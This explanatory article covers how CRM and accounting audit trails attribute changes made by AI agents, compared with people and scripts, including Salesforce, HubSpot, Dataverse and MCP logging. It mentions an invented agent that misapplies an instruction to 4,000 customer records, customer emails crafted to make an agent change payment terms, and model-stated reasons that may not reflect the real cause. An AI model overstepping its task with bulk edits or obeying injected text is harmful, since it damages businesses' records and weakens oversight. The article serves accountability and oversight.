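# Audit trails for AI agent actions: telling human from automated changes in CRM and accounting records

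## How change histories name an author, and why shared access defeats them

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of the changes that people and software make to data. An entry normally holds the time of the change, the old and new values, and an identifier for whoever made it. Companies use audit trails to find where an error came from, undo it, and establish who is responsible for it. The identifier is usually an account name. When each account belonged to one employee, the account name was a good way to identify the person. It is much less reliable now that companies let AI agents edit their records. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions in other systems, and it often works through an account that people, scripts and other programs also use.

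The difficulty particularly affects customer relationship management systems (CRMs) and accounting systems. A CRM, such as Salesforce or HubSpot, stores a company's customers, contacts and sales. An accounting system, such as NetSuite or QuickBooks, stores invoices, payments and ledger entries. Companies often link the two. If the CRM holds the number of days a customer has to pay, and the accounting system copies that number onto invoices, a wrong edit to it in the CRM will put the wrong due date in the books.

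Many such systems keep a history for each field, or single item in a record, such as a phone number or a credit limit. Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* documentation describes the usual arrangement, in which an administrator chooses the fields to track and each later change to one of them adds a row to a separate history table. Changes to untracked fields add no rows. The standard version tracks up to 20 fields for each type of record and keeps the rows for 18 to 24 months. A longer-lasting version tracks up to 200 fields and keeps the rows until someone deletes them.

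### Accounts, tokens and the Model Context Protocol

An employee logs in to the CRM with a personal account. For other software, companies create integration accounts, which belong to no one person and let programs read and write records. A program usually presents an access token instead of a password. The token is a string that lets the program act with the rights of the account the token belongs to.

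The bearer token is a common type of token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines it as a token that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". A holder does not have to prove anything except possession. The CRM checks that the token is valid, looks up the account it belongs to, and writes that account's name in the history. If three programs hold copies of one token, the CRM writes the same name for all three. This is an example of shared access, in which more than one user or program uses the same account, password or token.

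AI agents now reach much business software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. A software maker or a third party runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools such as "find customer" or "update customer". When the agent decides to change a record, an MCP client in the AI application sends the server the tool's name and arguments, such as a customer number and a new value, and the server makes the change in the CRM. The protocol is widely used. Its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the 28 July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 servers in the directory for the company's Claude models and quotes a chief architect at Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks, in support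 of the new version.

An MCP request can carry the name and version of the client that sent it, but these do not settle who made a change. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification, makes the field for this information optional and describes its contents as "self-reported by the sender". The protocol does not verify them, and the specification advises developers not to rely on them for security decisions. Even an accurate entry identifies only the application and its version, not the employee who started it. The entry appears in the change history only if the server passes it on and the CRM has a column for it.

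Some MCP servers have made requests harder to trace by accepting a token that another service issued and forwarding it unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this, partly because the receiving system's logs may then show a source other than the server that sent the request. Following the rule prevents that error but does not identify the AI application behind the request. The same guidance describes servers that present one fixed client identifier to the outside system for every AI application.

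### An invented case: 4,000 changes in 21 minutes

The following case is invented. Between 02:10 and 02:31 one night, the payment terms on 4,000 customer records in a wholesaler's CRM change from 30 days to 60. The finance department notices in the morning, when its forecast of incoming cash drops. An administrator opens the change history and finds 4,000 rows like these:

| Time | Record | Field | Old value | New value | Changed by |
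|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | Customer 10482 | Payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | crm-integration |
| 02:10:04 | Customer 10517 | Payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | crm-integration |
| 02:10:05 | Customer 10533 | Payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | crm-integration |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 02:30:59 | Customer 29106 | Payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | crm-integration |

The account "crm-integration" has several users. A marketing sync copies customer data between the CRM and an email tool. A nightly script applies newly negotiated terms. An AI agent tidies records when one employee in sales or another in finance gives it a task. A contractor who set up the account a year ago still knows the password.

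"Who changed these records?" is really four questions, and they can have four different answers.

| Question | A possible answer in this case | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Which account did the CRM recognise? | crm-integration | Yes |
| Which executor performed the change: what person, script or agent? | The AI agent | No |
| Which initiator, a person or an event, caused the executor to act? | The employee in finance | No |
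| Which approver accepted the change before it took effect? | A sales manager, or nobody | No |

The answers lead to different remedies. If the executor was the agent, the administrator can stop the damage by switching the agent off, and switching off the marketing sync would achieve nothing. To find out why the change was made, the administrator has to look at the initiator. The employee in finance may have asked for 60 days "for our wholesale customers", and the agent may have applied that to every customer of a wholesaler. The approver's responsibility is separate and depends on what was reviewed, since a manager who accepted a preview of ten sample rows made a different mistake from one who read all 4,000. The initiator may not be a person, because a schedule can start a script and an edit to one record can set off an automation that edits others.

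### Why the account's name leaves the odds unchanged

The administrator may feel that 4,000 rows of evidence must favour some explanation over the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why they do not. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the candidate causes, and let L be the evidence in the "changed by" column. Then

P(Hᵢ | L) = P(L | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [P(L | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)]

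The left side is the probability of a cause after the administrator has read the log. P(Hᵢ) is its probability beforehand, and P(L | Hᵢ), the likelihood, is the probability that this cause would produce this log. The sum on the right is over all the candidate causes.

Under shared access, the CRM writes the same entry, "crm-integration", for every candidate that presents that account's token or password. Each likelihood therefore equals the same number c, in this case 1. The c in the numerator cancels the c in the denominator, and because the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1, P(Hᵢ | L) = P(Hᵢ). The administrator who thought the nightly script was 35% likely before opening the log should still think it 35% likely afterwards.

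More rows with the shared name do not help identify who or what made the changes. Each row has a likelihood of 1 under every candidate, so 4,000 of them together still have a likelihood of 1. Protecting the log against alteration would not help either, because an authentic row with the shared name is still equally probable under each cause.

The argument depends on the likelihoods being equal, and the account's name is only one part of a row. Anything else in the log that would differ depending on what caused the change can shift the odds. In the wholesaler's history, only the time can do this.

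### What speed and timing can exclude

Four thousand changes in 21 minutes is slightly more than three a second, which is too fast for hand editing, so the administrator can rule that out. A person could still be responsible, because the contractor could have uploaded a spreadsheet with 4,000 rows for the CRM to process automatically. The speed also fits the marketing sync, the nightly script and the AI agent.

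An AI agent's edits can arrive with the same timing as a script's. HubSpot offers a command-line tool, the Agent CLI, through which an agent can work on a company's CRM, and recommends it for updating records in bulk "across hundreds of contacts or companies at once". The agent can write a script for the job and run it without the language model reasoning through each step, so there may be no pause before each edit to show that an agent is at work. HubSpot also lets people use the Agent CLI for their own scripts, so proof that a change was made through the tool would not show that an agent was using it.

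The time of a change is also weak evidence of who made it, because scripts and agents can both run on schedules. A change at two in the morning suggests a scheduled job, but that job could be the wholesaler's nightly script or an agent. One of HubSpot's sample instructions for the tool begins "Every Monday at 8am", and HubSpot's announcement of the public beta recommends it for scheduled automations and for background tasks that run without a person involved. An employee can also give an agent a task at five in the afternoon and have it start when the office is empty.

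The table uses invented figures to show how much such evidence can establish. It splits the contractor into two cases, uploading a file and editing by hand. The speed column rules out hand editing and treats 190 changes a minute as equally probable under every other cause. The last column adds the generous assumption that a start at 02:10 is four times as probable if the script made the changes as under any other remaining cause.

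| Cause | Before the log | After the account's name | After the speed | After the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly script | 35% | 35% | 37% | 70% |
| Marketing sync | 30% | 30% | 32% | 15% |
| AI agent, started from sales | 15% | 15% | 16% | 8% |
| AI agent, started from finance | 10% | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| Contractor, by file upload | 4% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Contractor, by hand | 6% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

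Timing can help, so an investigator should use it. A 70% chance that the script was responsible is a good reason to read its files first, but a 30% chance that it wasn't is too high to tell an auditor that it was. Timing also doesn't change the three-to-two odds between the employee in sales and the employee in finance, because the same agent makes the same edits at the same speed whichever of them started it. To choose between them, the administrator needs a record from outside the CRM, such as the agent's history of the tasks it received, if anyone kept one.

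### What the missing answer costs in repair

The calculation so far assumed that all 4,000 changes had a single cause, but nothing in the log supports that. Suppose two executors were running in the same 21 minutes. The nightly script gave 60 days to 1,400 customers who had negotiated it, and the AI agent gave 60 days to 2,600 who had not. The rows interleave, and all of them have the same field, old value, new value and account.

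The administrator can filter the history by account and restore the old value in every row. That corrects the 2,600 wrong records but also makes the 1,400 correct ones wrong, and those customers will get invoices due a month earlier than their contracts allow. If the administrator changes nothing, the 1,400 records stay correct but the other 2,600 customers can pay a month late. The log can't separate the two groups, so someone has to compare each record with the customer's contract. At two minutes each, checking all 4,000 takes about 133 hours.

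A run identifier, a value shared by all changes made in one execution of an agent or script, would reduce this to a single search. The administrator would find two values in the column, check a few contracts from each group, and undo one group. The identifier would help less if the agent had made all 4,000 changes in one run and 1,400 of them were correct. Then the administrator would need the instruction and the data the agent had worked from to see which customers the instruction covered.

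If staff correct some records by hand the next day, a later blanket restoration will overwrite their corrections too, unless whoever runs it first checks that each field still holds the value from the night before.

### Misattributions that users have reported

The wholesaler is imaginary, but users of real systems have described the same confusion on vendors' forums, some before AI agents were in common use. Each post is one person's report about one company's set-up, so the posts cannot show how often such errors happen, but they show several ways a history can mislead.

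Salesforce can attribute changes made by its own automations to a different account. Chris_Willis1 (2024) explained in *Why is Marketo the Last Modified User* how this leads to a dispute between two administrators. Marketo, Adobe's marketing software, exchanges data with Salesforce through an account that the post calls "Marketo Sync". A Salesforce administrator sees that "Marketo Sync" has changed a field unrelated to marketing, and complains. The Marketo administrator checks Marketo's activity log, which attributes the update to "sfdc", meaning Salesforce.

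According to the post, both logs are correct. Marketo had updated a record, which triggered an automation inside Salesforce that changed the other field. The automation had no user of its own, so Salesforce recorded the user whose update had triggered it. In terms of the four questions, the history showed the initiator's account where the Salesforce administrator expected the executor's. The post recommends moving such automations to a separate tool with its own Salesforce user, so that the tool's changes appear under its own name.

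NetSuite, Oracle's accounting and business management software, can record a script's changes under a user's name. In *Context needed in System notes*, Klett (2019), a senior developer at a technology company, admitted to having accused users of foolish edits because of the change history, then finding that a script had made them. The reverse had also happened. Klett asked for a "context" column showing the route by which each change arrived. In Klett's example, one user appears to change a field back and forth ten times in a day, but two of the changes came through web services, one from the screen and seven from a script. Without the column, all ten look like the user's own edits. With it, an investigator could distinguish the changes by route, although two scripts that use the same route would still look alike.

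In the ServiceNow case, an AI agent made the change, and the history showed no recognisable name. ServiceNow sells software for running internal services such as IT support and human resources. In the forum post *How to find AI agent updated history*, the user divyanshupa describes having built an agentic workflow that updates an employee's medical policy. The update worked, but the history attributed it to an internal identifier that divyanshupa could not find anywhere in the system and that was different for every run. Such an identifier could be very useful for telling runs apart, but it identifies the executor only if an investigator can look it up and find out which agent it stands for. Divyanshupa asked how to see in the record's history that an agent had made the change. A reply suggested searching ServiceNow's agent tables, or its audit table for the agent's user account.

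In *Source of API that's changing our custom contact property*, HubSpot customer tomschoorstra reported that an API had undone a bulk edit to a "Customer Tier" field some days after staff made it. The company's developers did not use that field, and the customer could not identify the source from the history. Another forum member looked at the underlying data for the change and traced it to what appeared to be a meeting booking, so the system had stored more than the customer had found in the history.

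### Agents that the history names, and agents that it does not

HubSpot's change history is now more informative than that old complaint might suggest. HubSpot publishes a list of several dozen "change sources", the labels that appear beside an edit. When an employee edits a record on screen, the history shows the employee's name and email address. File imports, workflows and updates through the batch interface have their own labels. For custom agents built inside HubSpot, a feature still in beta, the history shows the agent's name and who created it. This identifies the executor, but the agent's creator is not necessarily the person who started it on a given night.

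HubSpot's change history labels a change made by an outside application only as "Integration". It also stores the application's identifier, according to HubSpot's *Bugfix* notice, so an investigator can tell one connected application from another. But if two employees and a scheduled task all work through the same application, their changes are recorded under the same identifier.

The audit trail also depends on the credential used to connect the Agent CLI to HubSpot. If someone logs in personally, the token has that user's permissions, and the tool's status command shows both the user and the account. The other method is a service key, a token with rights over the company's whole HubSpot account. With a service key, the status command shows only the account, and HubSpot warns that the key "will not include a per-user audit trail".

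HubSpot recommends the personal login for most work, but during the beta it requires the service key for most deletions and for changes to the structure of the database. A company that wants an agent to delete stale records will therefore often have to use the service key, which leaves no user's name, even though these operations are the hardest to reverse. The Agent CLI logs destructive operations locally, on the computer where it ran, so an investigator who does not know who made a change may not know which computer to check.

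The tool can also preview every change so that a person can review the plan first. This is a sensible safeguard against a mistake like the wholesaler's, and it gives the changes a human approver. But an investigator can identify that approver months later only if someone recorded the person's name, the time and the exact list of changes they saw.

### How common shared access is

Security guidance discouraged shared accounts long before AI agents existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its catalogue of security controls, lists shared and group accounts among the types that organisations may wish to prohibit. If an organisation permits them, NIST tells it in the *Account Management* control to set conditions for their use and consider the added risk from "the lack of accountability". NIST also calls for a process to change the password when someone leaves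 the group. The invented wholesaler had no such process, so the contractor remains a suspect. Changing the password would have ruled out the contractor, but the sync, the script and the agent would still be just as hard to tell apart.

Companies have carried the habit over to AI agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. Asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 43% said that it used a shared or generic service account, 31% a human user's identity, 52% an application or workload identity, and 36% a dedicated identity of its own. The answers overlap because many companies use several methods at once.

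The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% cannot clearly tell the actions of agents from those of people. In the full report, the 68% are those who could not do so "very clearly", which may include many who can do it fairly well. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey also covered business systems in general, so its figures may not hold for CRM and accounting software.

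The same respondents were more confident that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. While 69% agreed that they could, only 25% agreed strongly and 44% agreed "somewhat". The survey did not test whether they could identify who had made a given set of changes.

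## Salesforce: integration accounts, agent accounts and agents acting as employees

An AI agent can edit Salesforce records under a shared integration account, its own account, or an employee's account. In each case, Salesforce puts a single user's name beside the change. Separate logs may show which application made the change and by what route, but they are kept for different periods and sometimes cost extra.

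### What Salesforce keeps about an edit

Every record has a created-by field and a last-modified-by field, each of which holds one user. Each edit overwrites the last-modified-by field, so the previous user's name remains only in field history, and only if that user's edit changed a tracked field.

For support cases, Softbuilder, a maker of database design tools, lists nine columns in that history: a row identifier, a deletion marker, the case, the user, the time, the field, its data type, and the old and new values. CData's *CaseHistory* reference describes the user column as the ID of the user who made the change. There is no column for the application, the request or the AI agent. The rows are always read-only, according to Salesforce's *CaseHistory* page, so nobody can edit the user ID later.

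Employees can see only the latest 18 months of this history on screen, according to Salesforce's training material. Only programs can read older rows or the paid archive, Field Audit Trail. Salesforce excludes long text fields from tracking, so if an agent rewrites a long case description, the investigator will not find the old wording in the history. Deleting a record also deletes its history, except for copies in the archive. By default, Salesforce archives rows only after 18 months, so the history of a recent case can disappear along with the case.

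The setup audit trail records changes to Salesforce's configuration, such as new permissions, but does not record an employee closing a case. It can still help explain that kind of change, for example by showing who gave an agent the right to edit cases. According to Salesforce Negotiations, a site for buyers of the software, this and other standard logs are typically kept for 180 days. *Top 12 Salesforce Winter ’27 Features for Admins* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the Winter '27 release also lets administrators track up to 20 fields on user accounts, which is useful when someone may have altered an agent's account.

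### What the event logs add, and how long they last

Event logs record activity but not field values. The most useful one here is API Total Usage, which covers requests that programs send to Salesforce. Salesforce documents columns for the user, time, application, network address, type of record and request identifier. For requests through REST, a common web interface, the logged path can include the ID of the individual record.

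The log also has a column called API client category. This is a change context, meaning a log field that records how a change arrived. Its values include LIGHTNING_UI for Salesforce's own screens, EXTERNAL_APPLICATION for outside programs, AGENTFORCE_AGENT for agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, and SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP for MCP servers run by Salesforce. Klett wanted such a column in NetSuite's change history itself.

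Companies on the main business editions get this log free, but it is kept for one day, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Event Monitoring*. For customers who pay for the monitoring add-on, the default is one year, according to *Using Event Monitoring*. The July 2026 version of that guide listed 30 days, and a Salesforce training page still lists 30, so administrators should check their own setting.

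Daily log files appear at least a day after the event. Salesforce warns that they are not "a system of record" and can have gaps, for instance after it moves a customer's system to another part of its infrastructure. A program may therefore have made a request even if the files have no row for it.

### One closed case, four routes

*Logging What AI Agents Do in Salesforce* (Pingili, 2026) describes an agent that reads a customer's reply, decides the problem is solved, and changes the support case's status from open to closed. A week later, the customer calls to complain that the problem was not solved. The case history shows the time of the change, the old and new status, and the name "Integration User". If the company has only the free event logs, the relevant log file is no longer available.

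The same edit can reach Salesforce by at least four routes:

| Route | Name in the case history | What the API log can add | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared integration account | The integration account | Application and network address | Executor, initiator and approver |
| Autonomous agent with its own user | The agent's user | AGENTFORCE_AGENT, if the agent sent an API request | Initiator and approver |
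| Employee-facing agent | The employee | AGENTFORCE_AGENT, on the same condition | Executor and approver |
| Outside AI client through a hosted MCP server | The employee | SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP and the application | Executor, if nobody can match the two logs; whether a person or a schedule started the task; approver |

When several programs share an integration account, the API log can sometimes tell them apart where the history cannot. If a marketing sync and an AI agent connect through separately registered applications, the application column will distinguish them. If they share one registration, the network address might distinguish them. But the application name shows only which application the token was issued to, and someone else may be using that token. In 2025, for example, thieves used tokens issued to Salesloft's Drift chat tool to take companies' Salesforce data. The log also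 has no columns for which employee gave the agent its task or who approved the result.

In Pingili's design, code inside Salesforce calls a language model to decide what to do and then updates the case itself. The API log covers requests that arrive through Salesforce's programming interfaces, so it may have no useful row for that update.

An autonomous Agentforce agent that answers customers runs as a dedicated user, because a customer in a public chat has no Salesforce login that the agent could use. Salesforce's *Top Innovations in the Winter ’27 Release* describes agents that run whole workflows, including resolving service cases. If the administrator gives each agent its own user, that account is an agent identity, meaning an account that only one agent uses, and the case history correctly shows that agent as the executor. The history does not show which customer's message started the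 work or whether a supervisor approved closing the case.

Employee-facing agents, by contrast, are logged in as the person they are helping, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*. This is delegated access, in which an agent acts with a person's permission and rights. Salesforce's *Jen’s Top Winter ’26 Features for Admins* introduces one such agent that closes cases. A service representative gives it the case number, and it finds the record and changes the status. The history row is the same as if the representative had changed the status by hand. As in the "Marketo Sync" dispute, the name in the row is the initiator's, and a reader can easily take it for the executor's.

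The API log might show that an agent made a change. Besides the AGENTFORCE_AGENT category, it has separate labels for two kinds of agent action written in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. But an agent can also run a flow, an automation that administrators build without code, and a change made by a flow inside Salesforce may not involve an API request.

The remaining route is for AI clients outside Salesforce, such as Claude or ChatGPT, which connect through Salesforce's hosted MCP servers, generally available since 29 April 2026. An employee logs in to Salesforce through a browser and allows the client to connect. The client can then read and change records through the server. Belmont (2026) writes in *Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers Are Now Generally Available*, "If the agent updates a record, that person's name appears in the audit trail". The closed case therefore has the employee's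 name beside it.

An employee may have approved that closure in the AI client. Salesforce attaches hints to its MCP tools, such as that a tool deletes data, which a client can use to decide when to ask for confirmation. Salesforce's *Best Practices* calls these "hints, not enforcement", because some clients ignore them. The API log has no column for the employee's response, so an investigator would need the client's records to find out whether the employee saw a prompt and what it contained.

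### What "full user attribution" covers

Salesforce's security guidance for hosted MCP servers states that agent actions appear in the API logs "with full user attribution". Administrators can find these actions by filtering the API Total Usage files for SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP in the client category column. Philippe Ozil of Salesforce explains that the files are in the Event Log File Browser.

The statement is accurate about the user. Salesforce does not let a company connect a hosted server through a service account, and Ozil calls sharing an integration user across sessions an "anti-pattern". Salesforce (2026) likewise tells administrators who connect Claude to issue tokens for named users. Connecting through a hosted server therefore avoids the problem in the hypothetical wholesaler example, where one account represented two employees.

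But the field history has no column for the mark that distinguishes the agent from its user, so someone who reads the case's history will see an employee closing it. Some copies of the API log also lack the mark. Salesforce's *ApiTotalUsageEventLog*, which administrators can query directly, has no client category field, and neither does the copy in Salesforce's *Sfdc Api Total Usage Event Log DMO*. To find the mark, an investigator needs the downloadable log files.

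The filter also finds only traffic through Salesforce's own servers. If a company builds its own MCP server on top of Salesforce's ordinary interfaces, calls from an agent using that server won't carry the mark, so an empty result doesn't rule out an outside AI agent. Salesforce advises against building such a server, partly because the company would lose the record of individual requests. Among calls that do carry the mark, those from Claude and ChatGPT may look alike if both connect through one registered application, so Ozil recommends registering each separately.

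A change recorded under a user's name may have been made when the user was not present. The employee has to log in to connect an AI client, but Ozil notes that the resulting authorisation lasts a year by default. During that time, a client that can run scheduled tasks could close a case under the employee's name while the employee is asleep. Administrators can shorten the authorisation period to reduce the risk from old connections, but this does not help identify who or what started a particular task.

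### Joining the history to the API log

Salesforce's documentation gives no common identifier for a history row and an API log row, so the investigator has to match them on the details they share. For the closed case, the investigator takes the user, time and case ID from the history, then searches that day's API log for successful MCP requests by the same user, on the same type of record, within a second or two of the time in the history.

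If the log's path column contains the case ID, the match is strong. Salesforce's example of a path with a record ID is for an ordinary REST request, but its MCP guidance lists only operations, types of data and times. A company can find out in advance what its logs contain by closing a test case through an MCP client and reading the resulting row.

The ID matters if, for example, an employee asks Claude to close 40 resolved cases and meanwhile closes another by hand. Claude sends one request per case, so the history gains 41 rows under one name in a minute, while the API log gains 40 rows with the MCP mark. If the API rows include case IDs, the investigator can identify the manual closure. If they hold only the record type "Case", the investigator can tell from the counts that one closure was made another way, but may not be able to tell which.

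Automations can change records without a matching request in the API log. Suppose the agent updates a customer's contract and a flow responds by closing the customer's open cases. The log then has a request for the contract, made around the time the cases were closed, but may have none for the cases.

Companies that plan ahead can get a better connection from change events, which are notifications that Salesforce sends to subscribed programs when records change. According to Salesforce's *ChangeEventHeader Fields*, each event contains the IDs of the changed records, the user, a key for the transaction and, for changes made through an API, the API's name. It can also contain an identifier for the client program, which an investigator could compare with the client name in the API log.

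The client sets that identifier, if it sets one at all, so it is weaker evidence than the user's login. Salesforce's list of interface names does not include hosted MCP servers, and the documentation does not state that the transaction key is the same as the API log's request identifier. A program must also subscribe to the events and store them before the investigation starts.

### What Agentforce session records hold

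Agentforce can keep much more detailed records of its own agents if administrators switch on session tracing, which stores the data in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform. Session tracing records user inputs, agent responses, reasoning steps, calls to the language model and safety checks, according to Salesforce (2025). If an Agentforce agent closed a case, these records could show both the request and how the agent interpreted it.

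Salesforce's *AI Agent Session DMO* describes the session record, which lists the participant who started the session, the channel, and links to any chat or voice call the session came from. A session contains interactions, which contain steps. Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction Step DMO* includes fields for the action's name, its input and output, and the agent's working variables before and after the action. These records can identify the initiator when the field history shows only the agent's user.

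Neither type of record has a field that links to the changed case. The action's input may well include the case number, since the agent needed it to find the case, but the investigator has to search the text for it. A newer log, in Salesforce's *Ai Agent Session Log DMO*, covers tool use, authentication and delegation between agents. It stores the details as structured text whose layout varies with the type of event, so it too may contain the case number but has no dependable link to the case.

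A separate option, Agent Platform Tracing, records a span for each operation behind an agent's action, including its duration and result. Spans and session records share a trace ID, so an administrator can go from an employee's words to the flow the agent ran and the database operation that followed (Scott, 2026, *Agent Platform Tracing*).

Scott's sample trace includes the record type and the number of rows affected, but no record IDs. Operation names in the trace can also mislead an investigator. One span is named "createrecord", but its attributes show that the flow was looking up an account and found none. Tracing covers only activity after an administrator enables it, so turning it on after a customer complains won't capture the activity that led to the complaint.

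### Inherited permissions and clear authorship

Running an agent as the employee improves security because, when the agent uses a hosted MCP server, Salesforce applies the employee's own limits on records, fields and operations. If a service representative may close cases but may not change a customer's payment terms, an agent running as that representative cannot change them either, even if a customer's email contains text designed to make it try. An agent running under an integration account with broad permissions could change them, because Salesforce would check that account's permissions instead.

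A dedicated agent user falls between the two. The administrator can restrict it to case records, but everyone who uses the agent then acts with the same rights. A flow that an administrator has configured to run with system rights can also bypass the limits of whichever user started it.

An employee's permissions may still be far wider than the task requires. Glean, which sells workplace AI agents, warns that an agent can inherit all of an executive's access. Salesforce addresses this by offering several servers, including one that can only read records and one that can create and update them but not delete them. An agent that closes cases needs only the second kind of access. Glean also points out that a scheduled agent can stop working when a person's token expires, unless the agent has its own credentials.

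When an agent uses an employee's identity, the employee appears as the author of the agent's changes. Belmont writes that every MCP transaction carries the user's accountability as well as the user's permissions. A company may reasonably decide that employees answer for the agents they connect. But to apply that policy fairly, a manager needs to know whether the employee closed the wrong case, asked the agent to close it, or made a sensible request that the agent misread, and the case history is identical for all three.

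Naming the agent instead creates the opposite complaint. In *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it*, a ServiceNow customer objects that the activity log shows "AI" as the updater when a user was adding comments. A respondent defends the entry because the agent performed the update. Both have a point, since the customer wants to see who initiated the update and the respondent is describing what carried it out. Glean records the agent's own account as the author of the change and separately logs the triggering person or schedule.

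Pingili proposes a way to store this information in Salesforce. The company creates a custom record type, and its code writes one entry for every agent action. Each entry links to the case and to the user whose activity triggered the agent. It records the tool used, its inputs, the context available to the agent, the result and the agent's stated reason. The code makes the reason a required argument of every tool, so the model must supply it along with the case ID and the new status. Someone looking at the closed case can open the entry directly.

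This provides the link to the record, which is missing from Salesforce's session data, and it would work whether the agent ran as an employee or under its own account. It covers only actions that pass through the company's code, so an agent with another route to the case could close it without leaving an entry. The model generates the stated reason, which may not be the real cause of the decision. The saved inputs and context are stronger evidence, because an investigator can use them to check whether the customer had written that the problem was solved. Pingili's list has no field for an approver, so a company that requires someone to review closures would have to add one.

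## Microsoft Dataverse: marking AI edits and giving agents their own accounts

Dataverse is the database under Dynamics 365, Microsoft's CRM. Its standard audit record has columns for two users, while Salesforce's field history has one. In September 2025 Microsoft announced separate labels for records that an AI agent creates or updates, and in May 2026 it began previewing accounts for individual agents. With these features, it is possible to tell who or what carried out a change much more often than with a shared integration account. But they depend on settings that an administrator has to switch on. Explaining an agent's edits also requires a record of the agent's configuration, and that record has had gaps.

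### The audit record, field by field

Dataverse keeps its audit trail in a table called Audit. Microsoft lists the columns, of which these matter most to an investigator:

| Column | Name on screen | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CreatedOn | Changed Date | When the operation took place |
| ObjectId and ObjectTypeCode | Record and Entity | The record, and the table it belongs to |
| UserId | Changed By | The user who changed the data |
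| CallingUserId | Calling User | The account that made the request on another user's behalf; otherwise empty |
| Operation | Operation | The broad type, such as create, update or delete |
| Action | Event | A more specific type, such as "Merge" or "Update - AI assisted" |
| AttributeMask | Changed Field | Numbers that stand for the changed fields |
| ChangeData | Change Data | Details of the change |
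| TransactionId | Transaction Id | A value shared by all rows from one transaction |
| TimeToLiveInSeconds | Time To Live In Seconds | How long the row should last |

According to Microsoft's *Retrieve the history of audited data changes*, the Calling User column is filled in only for impersonation, in which one account makes a request on behalf of another user. If a customer portal's account, "portal-service", saves an edit on behalf of an employee in finance, the row shows the employee under Changed By and "portal-service" under Calling User, so a reader can see that software was involved. If an AI agent used its own account to make requests this way, the row would show both the agent and the employee.

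The transaction identifier links rows that Dataverse saved as part of one operation, so it can connect an edit with any automatic changes made in the same transaction. It does not identify an agent's whole run, because an agent that updates 4,000 customers one at a time produces 4,000 transactions, each with a different identifier.

Programs that read the audit trail can easily miss who made a change. When a program requests a record's full history through the web interface, Microsoft returns the old and new values without the user or the time. The version for .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, includes the user and the time. A single query can look up the details of the Changed By user or the Calling User, but not both. Dataverse cuts off long values at about 5,000 characters, so an administrator cannot use the audit trail to restore a long email that an agent has rewritten.

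For drop-down fields, the history by default displays an option's current label, even if the label was different when the user chose it. If an administrator renames "60 days" to "45 days" in a payment terms drop-down, the history will show old edits as changes to "45 days", even though users selected "60 days". Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing* describes a setting that keeps the original label, but that label appears only in the summary of all audit entries. The history tab on the record still displays the current one.

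### What must be switched on

An administrator has to turn on auditing for the environment (a separate company workspace with its own database), then for the table and the column. If auditing is off for the payment terms column, an agent can change every customer's terms and the audit trail won't show the old and new values.

Turning on auditing through the admin center's compliance page also covers a list of common tables, including accounts, contacts, leads, invoices and support cases. The list includes users and security roles, so an investigator may be able to find out who gave an agent permission to make an edit.

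Some tables do not support auditing, including those for notes, discounts, price list items and support case resolutions. An agent could therefore change a product's price in a price list and leave no audit row. Four tables, including one for knowledge-base articles, appear both on Microsoft's list of tables that cannot be audited and on its list of tables for which the compliance page turns on auditing. The safest way to find out whether one of these four is audited is to make a test edit and look for the audit row.

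The audit trail also doesn't record when data is read or exported, so those actions need separate activity logging. Without it, an investigator may know what an agent changed but not which records it read first.

### Labels for AI edits

In September 2025, Microsoft's *Dataverse Auditing* announced separate events for changes made by AI agents. They appear in the Action column as "Create - AI assisted" and "Update - AI assisted". Microsoft gives the example of a chatbot that updates a customer's preferences. Administrators can see the event, the agent, the columns it changed and the time, and can filter the audit summary by agent type.

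Dataverse stores this change context in the audit row itself, whereas Salesforce keeps its mark for agents in a separate log. If the invented wholesaler had used Dataverse and every agent edit had the label, the administrator would have found 2,600 rows marked "Update - AI assisted" and 1,400 marked "Update". The administrator could then have separated the agent's mistakes from the script's correct changes with one filter instead of 133 hours of checking contracts. The label would not have shown whether the employee in sales or the one in finance started the agent.

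Deletions have no corresponding label. If an agent deletes customer records it considers duplicates, the event appears as an ordinary "Delete", and only the account's name can show that an agent was responsible.

Neither the announcement nor the list of events explains how Dataverse recognises an AI edit. Microsoft can mark requests from its own agents, but an outside agent that writes a script and runs it through the ordinary programming interface may look like any other program, as with HubSpot's Agent CLI. The label is therefore good evidence that AI was involved, but its absence is much weaker evidence that AI was not. The word "assisted" also doesn't specify how much a person contributed, so the label alone would not distinguish an employee who accepts a suggested value from one who leaves the choice to an agent.

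### An account for each agent

Dataverse already had application users, which are accounts for software. Microsoft's *Create users* explains that Dataverse attributes a program's operations to its application user, not to the person using the program. Companies can create as many of these accounts as they like, so agents never had to share one. But an application user could belong to a script or a marketing sync as easily as to an AI agent.

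Microsoft Entra is the system in which companies manage their employees' and applications' identities. Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents, and a Dataverse agent user connects one of those identities to an account in a particular environment. Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a Sales Development Agent, which researches potential customers, writes to them and passes promising ones to salespeople. The company sets it up in four steps:

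1. The agent receives its own identity in Entra.
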